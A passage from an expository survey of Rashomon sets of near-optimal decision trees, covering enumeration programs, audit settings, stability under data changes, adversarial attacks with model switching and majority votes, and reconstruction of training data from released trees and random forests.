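In the developers' example, a first question splits ten records into two groups of five. The left group has five possible subtrees with three different scores, and the right group has three possible subtrees with two different scores. The program checks the six pairs of scores instead of all 15 combinations of subtrees. Five pairs are within the limit, and they represent 14 trees.

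Some sets are still too large to list. On the COMPAS data, a leaf penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15% of the best score give about 10¹² trees. The program can then store the number of trees in each group and draw trees at random with equal probability. The sample average is an unbiased estimate of the average over the set, which methods for sampling neural networks cannot guarantee.

The list also shows that ordinary sampling can miss most near-optimal trees. On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees from a statistical model found 488 different trees. Other methods, which trained trees on many subsets of the data, found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these methods were not near-optimal.

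### Faster programs

TreeFARMS often runs out of memory when there are many features. It also outputs trees in no particular order, so the best ones may be missing if a user stops it early. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a program that produces trees from best to worst.

SORTeD keeps a sorted list of partial trees for each side of a question and combines them only when it needs the next tree. Suppose the two best scores are 0.10 and 0.40 on the left and 0.10 and 0.32 on the right. The best combination scores 0.20. The next candidates are 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 and 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, so the program returns the first and saves the second for later. For the last two levels of a tree, it saves time by counting how often each pair of features occurs together instead of repeatedly splitting the data.

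In tests on 30 datasets, SORTeD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and mostly used less than 1 GB of memory. The user can stop it at any time, or ask for a number of trees instead of setting a tolerance. A list that stops early is still a complete Rashomon set, but for a smaller tolerance. Such a list may be enough to see which features matter. On 26 of 29 datasets, the five most important features were nearly the same for the best 100 trees as for the best 10,000. A shortened list is less suitable for finding a tree that behaves very differently from the best one, because SORTeD may not have reached such a tree before stopping.

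PRAXIS, described in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026), gives up the guarantee of a complete list for speed. For each candidate question, it uses a fast method to complete the tree on both sides, and drops the question if the completed tree's score exceeds the limit. The fast method looks only a little ahead, so its tree might score 0.24 when the best possible completion scores 0.22. With a limit of 0.23, PRAXIS would wrongly drop the question and could lose every near-optimal tree that starts with it. If PRAXIS later finds a better subtree on one side of a question, it allows more errors on the other side and searches again, which recovers some of the lost trees.

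Heile and colleagues ran the three programs with a maximum depth of 5, a leaf penalty of 0.02 and a tolerance of 3% of the best score. The table gives the time and peak memory for five of their datasets. "Unfinished" means a program needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB.

| Dataset | Records | Binary features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s, 3.7 GB | 7 s, 0.16 GB | 0.1 s, 0.13 GB |
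| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 min, 28 GB | 11 min, 1.1 GB | 0.8 s, 0.29 GB |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | 97 | unfinished | 30 min, 1.2 GB | 2 s, 0.20 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | unfinished | 34 h, 22 GB | 35 s, 0.28 GB |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | unfinished | unfinished | 40 min, 22 GB |

SORTeD is not always faster than TreeFARMS, the other exact program. On the diabetes data, it took slightly longer but used a fraction of the memory.

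Heile and colleagues compared PRAXIS's output with complete lists of trees for 22 datasets. With a leaf penalty of 0.02, PRAXIS found 100% of the trees, after rounding, on 20 of them. With a penalty of 0.005, which admits larger trees, the lowest average share found on any dataset was 98.4%. This comparison is possible only where an exact program finishes, so nobody knows what share PRAXIS finds on Higgs.

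Leaving out 1 or 2% of the trees hardly changes an average, but the omitted trees may be unusual, since PRAXIS misses those that begin with a question the fast method handles badly. An auditor still needs an exact program to prove that every near-optimal tree has a property.

### What the choice of cut points hides

All three programs need yes-or-no features, so someone has to decide where to cut continuous ones. If the only question about income is whether it is below $30,000, the list contains no tree that cuts at $35,000, however accurate that tree would be. A common approach uses three cut points per feature. Another trains a large model first and keeps the cut points that helped its predictions. This second approach suits a search for one good tree better than a search for all of them.

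*ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) avoids this choice by considering every possible cut point. Its program saves time by ruling out neighbouring cut points together. Suppose the limit is 75 errors, including the penalty, and the best tree that starts with a particular income cut has 85. Moving the cut so that eight people change sides can correct at most eight errors, which leaves at least 77, so the program can skip the new cut without testing it. Moving it past 12 people could bring the total down to 73, so the program has to check that cut.

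On bicycle-hire data, the exact version took 23 minutes and SORTeD took 24 hours. On Bank Marketing, which has 9,530 possible cut points, the exact version took almost six hours, and none of the earlier programs finished within 100 hours and 128 GB. An approximate version took six seconds.

Across 20 datasets and three leaf penalties, that approximate version found on average at least 94.5% of the trees found by the best method that finished. For the worst case, the researchers raised the tolerance from 3% to 3.75% and continued the search, which recovered the missing trees. The whole search took five and a half minutes, compared with more than 27 hours for the exact version. An auditor who suspects an approximate list is incomplete can do the same and then remove the trees above the original limit.

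ArborEnum can also start with few cut points and add more as it runs. Heile and colleagues did this on eight datasets to see what a small set of cut points misses. As they added cut points, the program found more trees, more features that at least one tree uses and more people who receive conflicting predictions. Most features appeared early, although on some datasets new ones still appeared late in the run. The number of people with conflicting predictions took longer to level off. An audit with a few cut points per feature may therefore identify most of the important features but still understate predictive multiplicity.

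### How the auditor's settings shape the set

Hsu and colleagues used TreeFARMS to list trees for their experiments on attacks and data reconstruction. With a maximum depth of 5 and a leaf penalty of 0.01, they found these average numbers of trees over five splits of the data:

| Dataset | Tolerance ε | Near-optimal trees |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.01 | 846,640 |
| Adult (census income) | 0.01 | 595,508 |
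| Credit (card defaults) | 0.01 | 127,601 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.02 | 1,525,531 |
| Diabetes | 0.04 | 99,962 |

These numbers do not show which dataset leaves the most room for choice, because the researchers adjusted the tolerance for each dataset until the set was large enough, usually more than 100,000 trees. The diabetes set is the smallest in the table even though it has the widest tolerance.

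On COMPAS, the set grows from about 847,000 trees here to about 10¹² with the settings mentioned earlier, which halve the leaf penalty and allow scores up to 15% above the best. If the best score is 0.35, that 15% is an additive tolerance of about 0.05, five times the one in the table.

Raising the leaf penalty can bring smaller trees into the set. In the loan example, the tree that splits only on missed payments scores 0.25 and is outside the set. With a penalty of 0.05 per leaf, that tree would score 0.31, the same as the three-leaf trees with 16 errors, and would be in the set even at ε = 0.

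A greater maximum depth can only add candidates, but the leaf penalty limits how many of them qualify. If members may score at most 0.36 and each leaf adds 0.01 to the score, no member can have more than 36 leaves, whatever the maximum depth. More cut points also add candidates, but they can remove members. If a new cut point lowers the best score, the limit falls too, and trees that only just met the old limit no longer qualify.

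A developer who wants an audit to find little disagreement could therefore choose a small tolerance, shallow trees and few cut points. An auditor can guard against this by fixing the settings before seeing the results, or by repeating the analysis with different settings. The audit report should also state the features and the maximum depth, because the list is complete only for trees that use those features and stay within that depth. If the deployed model is a neural network, a complete list of trees shows which simple alternatives exist, but not how other near-optimal networks behave.

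### Searching the list for a trustworthy tree

Once the list exists, an auditor can calculate any property for each tree and pick the best. *The Rashomon Set Has It All* (Hsu, Cao, Semenova and Zhong, NeurIPS 2025) tested this approach on seven measures of trustworthiness, covering properties such as robustness, fairness and stability. It compared trees from the list with models from methods designed to optimise each property, and found individual trees that performed as well as the specialised models.

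An institution can therefore use one search in place of several specialised training methods. However, Hsu and colleagues explain that the study looked for each property separately. The most robust tree may not be the fairest, and the results do not show that any single tree does well on both properties. An institution that needs both would have to search for trees that pass both tests, and might find none.

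Among hundreds of thousands of trees, some will also look unusually fair or robust on the data at hand by chance. The auditor should therefore choose a tree using one part of the data and measure its properties on another.

The list can also be used to find good trees by a different measure of accuracy from the one that defined it. When few people default, a tree can achieve high accuracy by predicting that everyone will repay. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this by giving equal weight to the error rates among defaulters and repayers. On one dataset in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, the best tree by ordinary accuracy made the same prediction for every case, while the best by balanced accuracy had six leaves.

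The paper proves that an auditor does not need a separate search for the balanced score. If the larger group makes up a share q of the records, every tree with a balanced score of at most δ has an ordinary score of at most 2qδ. In the loan example, 72% of borrowers repaid, so a list of all trees with ordinary scores up to 1.44δ contains every tree with a balanced score up to δ. The auditor only has to calculate the balanced score of each listed tree and remove those above δ.

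### Alternatives to a list

Some simple models have continuous weights, so nobody can list them, but a formula can still describe the set. In linear regression with squared error, the near-optimal weights w form an ellipsoid around the best weights ŵ:

(w − ŵ)ᵀ E[xxᵀ] (w − ŵ) ≤ ε

Here x is the vector of features and E[xxᵀ] is the average of their pairwise products. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the weights can change a lot without affecting the predictions much, for example when two features carry almost the same information. *Additive models* replace each feature's weight with a curve and add up the contributions of all features. Risk can then rise with age up to a point and fall afterward. Heile and colleagues mention a method by Zhong and colleagues (2023) that approximates the set for such models by sampling around the best weights.

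Another approach skips the list and asks directly for the most extreme member of the set. The auditor chooses a property, such as the share of good borrowers that a model refuses, and has an optimisation program solve:

maximise property(f) subject to objective(f) ≤ objective(f̂) + ε

In the loan example, the answer is one of the trees that split on missed payments and debt. These trees refuse 4 of the 72 borrowers who repaid, and the other two trees in the set refuse 3. If the standard allows 5 refusals, this single result proves that every tree in the set passes. Langlade and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind to study fairness and sparsity.

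The optimisation program must find the true maximum, or at least prove an upper bound on it, because a suboptimal solution could miss a worse model. The auditor also has to express the property in a form the program can handle, and run the program again for each new question. With a list, the auditor does the hard computation once and can then also calculate averages and count how many models pass.

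### Whether the list stays valid when the data change

Lenders receive new applications every day, so a list could be out of date by the time an auditor finishes examining it. Hsu and colleagues prove two theorems about how much the set can change.

Their theorem about populations applies when the mix of applicants changes, for example to include more young people, but people with the same features remain as likely to default as before. They measure the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the divergence is at most ε²/8, every model in the true Rashomon set with tolerance ε/2 for the old population is also in the set with tolerance ε for the new one.

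The proof first shows that a divergence this small can change the expected loss of any model by at most ε/4. If a model was up to ε/2 worse than the best, its loss may rise by up to ε/4 while a competitor's falls by up to ε/4, so the gap is at most ε.

For ε = 0.04, the theorem allows a divergence of only 0.0002. A shift of about that size occurs when the share of applicants with some trait moves from 50% to 51% and nothing else changes. To detect it reliably, an auditor would need about 39,000 records from before the shift and as many from after. Models may stay in the set after a larger shift, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The theorem also does not guarantee that models remain accurate, since a shift can make the task harder for all of them at once.

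The theorem about datasets is easier to apply because it concerns the empirical set, which an auditor can compute. If two datasets of n records differ in at most K records, every model in one dataset's set at tolerance ε is also in the other's set at tolerance ε + 2K/n. Changing K records can raise one model's error rate by at most K/n and lower another's by at most K/n, so the gap between them can grow by at most 2K/n.

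This lets an auditor prepare for changes to the data. Suppose a lender has 10,000 records and expects to correct up to 50 of them. To find the trees within a tolerance of 0.01 after the corrections, the auditor can now list all trees within a tolerance of 0.01 + 2 × 50/10,000 = 0.02. This list already includes any tree that could qualify later, so the auditor only has to recalculate the scores and drop the trees outside the 0.01 tolerance.

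*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* proves a similar result for removed records, so an auditor with a wide enough list can also test how the set would change without a particular group of people. When the researchers removed 1% of the records from a dataset about restaurant coupons, the best tree could change, but most trees that had scored well still scored well.

The guarantee weakens quickly as more records change. If 6% of the records differ, the tolerance has to grow by 0.12. A model that was within 0.03 of the best is then guaranteed only to be within 0.15 of the best, which few people would call near-optimal.

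Hsu and colleagues tested how the set behaves on four datasets, with a starting tolerance of 0.03. They altered between 0.25% and 6% of the records by removing some from one cluster of similar people and duplicating some from another. Each duplicate's outcome had a 50% chance of being reversed. They then computed the new set twice, once with the original tolerance and once with the wider tolerance from the theorem.

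Every original tree stayed in the set under the wider tolerance, as the theorem requires. Under the original tolerance, more trees dropped out as the researchers altered more records. The paper reports that nearly all the trees remained when 2% of the records had changed, and over 80% when 6% had. Its main text links these figures to the wider tolerance, but they appear to belong to the original one, since no trees dropped out under the wider one.

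For moderate changes, most of an old list therefore remains usable at the same tolerance, which is much better than the theorem guarantees. But the test counted only how many old trees stayed in the set, not how many new ones entered it. To make a claim about every tree in the set, an auditor still has to list the trees again or start with a wide enough tolerance.

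## Attacking one tree and testing the others

Researchers who have a complete list of near-optimal trees can attack one tree and run the altered inputs through all the others. Hsu and colleagues did this to test reactive robustness, the protection gained by switching to another near-optimal model after an attack. Switching helps only if the altered inputs fool the replacement less often than they fool the deployed model.

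### How easily an attacker can fool one tree

Hsu and colleagues first prove that a single model can be fragile. Their theorem concerns *rule lists*, decision trees that branch on one side only. A rule list checks its conditions in order and gives the prediction attached to the first one that holds. One of the best trees for the 100 past loans in the previous section works this way:

1. If the borrower missed no payment, predict "repaid".
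2. Otherwise, if the borrower has high debt, predict "default".
3. Otherwise, predict "repaid".

The theorem assumes that each rule predicts the more common outcome among the records it covers. The outcome that the first rule does not predict, here default, counts as positive. Of the n records, n₊ are positive, and n̄₊ of these fall under the rules that come before the first positive prediction. If each rule checks one feature and the attacker may flip one yes-or-no feature per record, the error rate rises by at least

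(n₊ − n̄₊)/n

The attacker can make the list err on every record that reaches the first positive rule. Flipping the feature in rule 1 gives a positive record a negative prediction, and flipping the feature in the first positive rule gives a negative record a positive prediction. When rules combine up to l conditions and the first positive rule is rule I, the attacker may need up to l + I − 1 flips.

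In the loan data, 28 of the 100 borrowers defaulted and 7 of those defaulters fall under rule 1, so the theorem guarantees that the error rate rises by at least 21 percentage points. It actually rises by 46 points, because the list makes 16 errors on the real records and 62 under attack. With one flip per record, the attacker can make the list err on all 35 borrowers who missed a payment and on 20 others who had high debt but repaid. The list also still errs on the 7 defaulters under rule 1.

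The guarantee is weak when positive outcomes are rare. If only 2% of borrowers default, the guaranteed rise is at most two percentage points.

Hsu and colleagues listed the near-optimal trees for COMPAS, FICO and a dataset of credit-card defaults, with a maximum depth of 4 and a tolerance of 0.01. They attacked each tree separately, flipping at most one feature per record. All but one of the trees lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy. The attack had no effect on the remaining tree, which was for the credit-card data.

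These losses are a worst case in two ways. The attacker may flip any feature, whereas a real applicant can misstate their income more easily than erase a missed payment from a credit file. Hsu and colleagues also assume that the correct answer stays the same after the flip. This makes sense if the applicant lied on the form, because a lie does not change the risk of default. But if the applicant really took on more debt, the new prediction may be right.

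The result is consistent with *The Rashomon Set Has It All*, which found individual near-optimal trees as robust as those from specialised methods. That study compared the trees' robustness with that of other models, and a tree can be as robust as the best available alternative and still lose most of its accuracy after one flip.

### How much of the damage another model can avoid

Suppose an attacker has altered the records to fool the best model f̂, and the institution considers switching to another model f. If f̂ is wrong about an altered record and f is right, the two models must disagree about it. The errors that f avoids therefore cannot outnumber the disagreements:

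error(f) ≥ error(f̂) − distance(f, f̂)

All three quantities are measured on the altered records, and the prediction distance is the share of those records on which the two models give different labels. Swapping the models in the same argument shows that f's error also cannot exceed f̂'s by more than this distance. For example, if the attacked tree errs on 90% of the altered records and another tree disagrees with it on 30%, the other tree errs on at least 60%.

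Disagreement is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the trees may disagree on records that the attacked tree gets right. Suppose the attacked tree errs on 50% of the altered records and another tree disagrees with it on 30%. With two possible outcomes, exactly one tree is right whenever they disagree. If all the disagreements are on records the attacked tree gets wrong, the other tree errs on only 20%. If they are all on records the attacked tree gets right, the other tree errs on 80%, and switching to it makes things worse.

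A very successful attack leaves less room for such useless disagreement. In the example with 90% errors, the attacked tree is right on only 10% of the records. The other tree disagrees with it on 30% of the records, so it must be right where the attacked tree is wrong on at least 20%. Its error rate is therefore between 60% and 80%.

An institution can't calculate this distance in advance, because the altered records do not exist before the attack. It can measure the distance on ordinary data, but that number can be very different. The loan data had two kinds of near-optimal tree. Both predict default only for borrowers who missed a payment, and only if these borrowers also have high debt (the "debt tree") or a new job (the "job tree"). This table shows how many errors each makes on the 100 records when the attacker may flip one feature per record:

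| Attack | Debt tree | Job tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 17 |
| On the debt tree, flipping debt if either flip works | 62 | 24 |
| On the debt tree, flipping missed payments if either flip works | 62 | 35 |
| On both trees where possible, otherwise on the debt tree | 62 | 41 |

The formula needs the number of disagreements on the altered records, because the attack creates new ones. Many of the altered records are of a kind on which the two trees differ. The trees disagree about 13 of the original records, and using that number would imply that the job tree makes at least 62 − 13 = 49 errors, when it makes 24 or 35.

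The attacks in the second and third rows do equal damage to the debt tree but not to the job tree. Both trees check for missed payments, so an attack that flips that feature is more likely to fool both. A replacement tree's robustness therefore depends partly on which of several equally good attacks the attacker happened to use.

### The angle between linear models

Hsu and colleagues can calculate the effect of an attack on a linear model exactly. Such a model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and predicts one outcome if the sum wᵀx is positive and the other if it is negative. With the outcome y coded as +1 or −1, the *margin* y·wᵀx is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the record moves further from where the prediction would change.

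The attacker may move each record by a distance η. The most harmful direction is straight against the weights ŵ of the best model, which gives x′ = x − ηy·ŵ/‖ŵ‖. Putting x′ into the margin of another model with weights w gives

y·wᵀx′ = y·wᵀx − η‖w‖cos(w, ŵ)

The last term is the damage, which depends on the angle between the two weight vectors. If a model's weight vector points in the same direction as the best model's, the cosine is 1 and the attack reduces the margin by the full amount. At 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5 and the reduction is half as large. At 90 degrees, the attack has no effect, and beyond that it increases the margin.

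With the exponential loss, e^(−margin), the attack multiplies the loss of a model with weights of length 1 by e^(η cos(w, ŵ)). For η = 1, the attack multiplies the loss of the best model by 2.7 and that of a model at 60 degrees to it by 1.6, and leaves the loss of a model at 90 degrees unchanged. If η is large enough, a model at a wider angle ends up with a lower loss than one at a narrower angle, even if its loss was higher before the attack.

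Whether near-optimal models can be at wide angles to each other depends on the data. If two features carry almost the same information, one model can rely on the first and another on the second. Their weights are then at right angles, so an attack on the first feature does not affect the second model. If each feature carries unique information, all near-optimal models point in roughly the same direction. Hsu and colleagues also warn that variety does not help against this attack when the models differ only by parallel shifts of the decision boundary, because there are no angles between them.

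### Attacking the best tree on six datasets

In the main experiment, Hsu and colleagues attacked the best tree in each of their lists of near-optimal trees for six datasets. The attack could change every feature by up to 0.1. They then measured every other tree's accuracy on the altered records and compared it with that tree's prediction distance from the best tree on unaltered validation data.

Trees further from the attacked tree, which was the best one, were generally more robust, and the most robust trees were far from it. Hsu and colleagues measure this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the more distant tree always has the higher accuracy under attack and 0 if there is no such tendency. The correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four (COMPAS, FICO, Diabetes and the card data).

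With two possible outcomes, the link between disagreement and accuracy under attack is partly arithmetic. If the attack fooled the best tree on every record, any other tree's accuracy on those records would equal its rate of disagreement with the best tree. Distance from the best tree on ordinary data also predicts which trees stay accurate under attack, which is useful because an institution can measure that distance before any attack.

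The correlation was weaker on Adult and Bank Marketing. On both datasets, some trees that made the same predictions as the best tree on ordinary data still did well under attack. This can happen when two trees check different features that nearly always coincide, and the attacker changes only one of them. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the sets for these two datasets may lack variety. The number of trees can't be the reason, since Bank Marketing had the most trees of the six datasets.

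Accuracy also limits the variety, because a member of the set can disagree with the best model on at most twice the best model's error plus ε. If the best model errs on 2% of people and ε is 0.01, the limit is 5%. When prediction is easy, near-optimal models therefore can't differ much on ordinary data, so an institution has less evidence for choosing a replacement in advance.

### Image classifiers and small neural networks

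Hsu and colleagues then tested switching on ten image classifiers from Feng and colleagues (2025). These are *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict whether a photograph shows concepts such as stripes or hooves, and then use those concepts to predict the animal. All ten share one large pretrained network that turns the photograph into numbers, but they differ in how they get from those numbers to concepts and animals.

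The researchers attacked each of the ten models in turn and ran the altered photographs through all of them. The attack worked in ten small steps and could shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change people hardly notice.

| | Animal correct | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, all models | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Altered photographs, attacked model | 44.0% | 85.6% |
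| Altered photographs, the other nine | 61.7% | 90.5% |

Most of the damage from the attacks carries over to other models, although Hsu and colleagues conclude that the attacks "transfer poorly". The attacked model loses 53 percentage points of accuracy, and switching to another model recovers about 18 of them. The replacement still misidentifies almost 40% of animals, compared with less than 3% before the attack.

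The shared network is a likely reason, because an attack that distorts its output affects every model built on it. Separately trained classifiers might do better. The table's figure is also an average over the other nine models, and an institution that could identify the best of them would recover more than that.

Small neural networks showed the same tendency as the trees. Hsu and colleagues trained networks on three datasets and sampled alternatives by adversarial weight perturbation. As they strengthened the attack on the best network, the most robust alternative resembled that network less and less. In another test, on wheat-seed data, even a pool of two networks was much more robust than one.

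These experiments used loose tolerances. The first allowed a member's loss to be 50% or 80% above the lowest, depending on the dataset, and the second allowed 30%. An institution might therefore not accept some of the surviving networks as near-optimal.

### Attacking several trees at once

All the experiments so far assume the attacker targets one known model. An institution that keeps switching models reveals more of them to outsiders over time, and an attacker can then look for inputs that fool several. In the loan example, an attacker who knows both trees raises the job tree's errors from 24 or 35 to 41.

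Hsu and colleagues tested such a joint attack on all six datasets. They drew 100 records from each, listed the near-optimal trees and chose up to ten, each time adding the tree that differed most from those already selected. After each addition, they searched for changes that would fool all the selected trees at once.

The joint attack did more damage to the group as a whole than an attack on the best tree alone, though less to the best tree. The joint attack weakened with each added tree, as accuracy under attack rose on average and for both the most and the least robust trees in the group. Hsu and colleagues infer that a varied set forces the attacker to choose between a strong attack that transfers badly and a weak one that works on every model.

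This is encouraging, but the joint attack has to fool all ten trees, and a real attacker does not. If a lender rotates among the ten, an altered application that fools seven of them will often succeed. An attacker who only tries to fool as many trees as possible has more changes to choose from. Ten trees are also a tiny part of lists of hundreds of thousands, and these ten were chosen to be as different as possible, which makes a joint attack harder.

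Hsu and colleagues add that joint attacks take a lot of computation. Their search goes through every combination of one leaf from each tree, and ten trees with five leaves each have almost ten million combinations. Computation is no longer an obstacle when the attacker may flip only one feature. With 44 yes-or-no features, trying every flip on ten trees takes 440 predictions per record.

They also cite Yao and colleagues (2025), who found that an attack prepared on a varied group of substitute models transfers better to models outside the group. So although variety helps a defender choose a replacement, it can also help an attacker who has their own varied collection of models.

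### Finding the replacement

Hsu and colleagues often report the accuracy of the best survivor, the model in the pool that does best on the altered inputs. To identify that model, an institution must know which inputs the attacker altered and what the right answers were. A lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a suspicious applicant defaults, and until then it cannot tell which trees judged that person correctly.

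According to Hsu and colleagues, an institution could notice an attack through monitoring of accuracy on recent data, unusual user behaviour, audits, staged attacks by its own testers, or experts' complaints about particular cases. They add that problems often affect a small region of inputs. Their theory covers the worst case, in which the attacker alters every record. In a local attack, the replacement has to differ from the deployed model only in the affected region.

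A small number of detected cases is a poor basis for choosing among many models. Suppose a lender has confirmed 20 altered applications and looks for trees that judge all 20 correctly. A tree that is right about 80% of such applications has a 1.2% chance of getting all 20 right. Among 1,000 such trees, about 12 would get all 20 right and still misjudge one altered application in five. The lender should therefore check its chosen tree on confirmed cases that it did not use in choosing the tree.

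If the lender has no confirmed cases, it can fall back on each tree's distance from the attacked tree on ordinary data. The rank correlations matter most in this situation. A distant tree is a sensible first guess on a dataset like COMPAS, but a less reliable one on Adult or Bank Marketing.

### Majority votes

An institution can also use several near-optimal models from the start and follow their majority vote. It then doesn't have to notice the attack first, but the vote fails whenever an attack fools half or more of the models. Hsu and colleagues derive upper bounds on how often this happens, based on how often an attack fools a single model and how strongly the models' failures are correlated.

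Suppose the attack fools each model on 30% of inputs, and any two models' failures have a correlation of 0.2. The share of models fooled is then 0.3 on average, and it varies from input to input. As the number of models grows, the variance of this share falls towards the correlated part, 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.042. The chance that the share reaches one half is at most

0.042 / (0.042 + (0.5 − 0.3)²) ≈ 0.51

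Adding more models can't push the bound on the vote's failure rate below 51%. Since a single model fails on only 30% of inputs, this doesn't show that voting helps. For the bound to guarantee that even a very large vote fails less often than a single model, the correlation would have to be below about 0.08.

The bound describes a worst case that is possible but not necessarily typical. If an attack fools half of the models on 51% of inputs and 9% of the models on the rest, the failure rate and the correlation are exactly as assumed, and every input in the first group produces a tie. An auditor therefore has to attack the vote itself, because the average robustness of its members doesn't determine how robust the vote is.

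### Attackers who train their own models

A replacement model protects an institution only while attackers can't predict how it behaves. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Magika, a neural network that Google uses to identify file types. Gmail used it to send attachments to the right malware scanner. Google had published the model, so an attacker could study an exact copy and disguise a harmful file as another type.

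The simplest defence was to publish one model but deploy a copy trained with a different random seed. With ten bytes altered per file, attacks fooled the copy they were prepared on in 90% of cases and another copy in 35%. This reduction is much larger than in the image test of Hsu and colleagues, where the models shared most of their network.

The advantage shrank as the attacker trained more substitute models. Nasr and colleagues prepared attacks that raised the average loss across the substitutes, and as the number of substitutes grew, the attacks' success rate approached that of a direct attack. The joint attack on trees, by contrast, became weaker with each added tree. Two likely reasons are that the attack on Magika didn't have to fool every substitute, and that networks trained with different seeds resemble each other more than trees chosen to be far apart.

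Changing the network's architecture or the part of the file it reads made attacks harder, but attackers with enough computing power could again succeed. The researchers found a defense that worked by scrambling each file with a secret key and training the network to read the scrambled files. Even an attacker who had trained 512 models with other keys gained little. Google deployed this version in Gmail. It does not protect against someone who obtains the key, and Nasr and colleagues caution that scrambling might reduce accuracy more on harder tasks.

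For a set of decision trees, the corresponding secrets are the training data and the choice of tree. The programs that list near-optimal trees are public, so an attacker with similar loan records can produce a similar list and look for flips that make most of its trees misclassify. Nobody has run this attack against an institution that switches trees. It would test reactive robustness more severely than an attack on the best tree alone.

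Some institutions might rotate models regularly instead of waiting for an attack, an approach known as *moving target defence*. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) proposes using a pool of neural networks to detect false measurements in electricity grids, and updating the pool regularly so that an attacker's knowledge becomes outdated. *MorphStrata* (2026) applies the idea to forecasts of weather and electricity use by altering randomly chosen parts of one trained network to create varied copies. The defence tended to work better when the copies were further apart. This agrees with the result for trees, although *MorphStrata* measures a numerical distance between the copies rather than the share of labels that differ.

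Picking a model at random for each query gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can submit the same input many times and average the answers to learn how the pool behaves as a whole. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) includes this averaging in its tests of defences because some defences rely on the randomness it removes. A lender can make averaging harder by limiting repeat applications or by always using the same model for a given applicant.

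The main alternative to switching is to train the deployed model against the new attack. An institution can do this without retraining from scratch, which Hsu and colleagues object is slow and expensive. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) develops a method for updating a model quickly when researchers publish a new type of attack, while keeping its robustness to earlier ones. An update can target the attack directly, whereas switching works only if the set already contains a suitable model. Switching is faster, so an institution could use another model from the set while it prepares the update.

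## Reconstructing training data from several released trees

An institution that switches trees after each attack, or publishes alternatives for outsiders to compare, makes several trees public that were fitted to the same training records. Someone who collects these trees may be able to work out details about the records that no single tree reveals.

### Combining the counts from two trees

Software for decision trees usually stores more than the questions and the predictions. The popular library scikit-learn also stores how many training records with each outcome reached each point in the tree. Suppose the lender with the 100 past loans publishes one of its near-optimal trees in this form. The tree splits first on missed payments and then on high debt:

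| Leaf | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 58 | 7 |
| Missed payment, no high debt | 10 | 5 |
| Missed payment, high debt | 4 | 16 |

An outsider can't tell from this tree alone how many of the 65 borrowers without a missed payment had high debt. The lender then publishes a second tree with the same questions in the opposite order. It makes the same predictions, but one of its leaves contains the borrowers with high debt and no missed payment, of whom 20 repaid and 5 defaulted. The outsider can subtract these from the first row and learn that 38 of the borrowers with neither problem repaid and 2 defaulted.

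The tree that splits on missed payments and then on new jobs is harder to combine with the others. Of the 21 defaulters who had missed a payment, 16 had high debt and 14 had a new job. The counts don't show which borrowers they cover, so from 9 to 14 of them could have had both. The true number is 11. A tree with all three questions on one branch would give the exact number.

Each additional tree released rules out some of the training datasets that were still possible. In the framework of *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, the data stay private only while the remaining datasets are numerous or varied enough that an attacker can learn little from them.

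### Rebuilding the data behind a random forest

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, 100 by default in scikit-learn. To make the trees differ, training considers only a random selection of features at each split. It often also uses *bootstrap sampling*, which gives each tree its own random sample of the records. The sample is as large as the original dataset, but some records appear in it several times and others not at all.

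*Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) presents DRAFT, a program that searches for training data that could have produced a given forest. DRAFT uses the questions in the trees and the counts in their leaves. The attacker also needs to know the number of records and the possible values of each feature.

Reconstructing the training data is a constraint problem. The unknowns are each record's features, its outcome and the leaf it reaches in every tree. Each record's features must satisfy the splits on the path to its leaf, and the records in each leaf must match the published counts. A solver assigns values to some of the unknowns, works out what follows from them, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

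Ferry and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a matching dataset exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because the counts in a typical forest overlap so much that the solver can rule out most wrong answers early.

They tested DRAFT on forests trained on 100 records from COMPAS, Adult or the credit-card data. To score a result, they paired each rebuilt record with a real one so that the pairs differed as little as possible overall, then calculated the share of yes-or-no features that were wrong. Random guessing gets 21 to 26% of these features wrong.

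Without bootstrap sampling, the error fell to zero on all three datasets for the deepest forests. The table gives average solving times for forests of 100 trees with no depth limit:

| Dataset | Error of random guessing | Time for 100 records | Largest test | Time for largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 21% | 101 s | 1,500 records | 2.0 h |
| Adult | 25% | 196 s | 750 records | 3.9 h |
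| Credit | 26% | 165 s | 500 records | 1.7 h |

The error stayed at or close to zero in the larger tests. On Adult and Credit, a size limit in the solver's software prevented tests with more records. The attack also worked on inaccurate forests. Those trained on 100 COMPAS records predicted only about 58% of new cases correctly, and DRAFT still rebuilt their training data exactly.

With bootstrap sampling, DRAFT recovered about 90 to 95% of the data on average, compared with 74 to 79% for random guessing. The average excludes runs in which the solver found no matching dataset in time, which happened in four of five runs on the credit data with the default settings.

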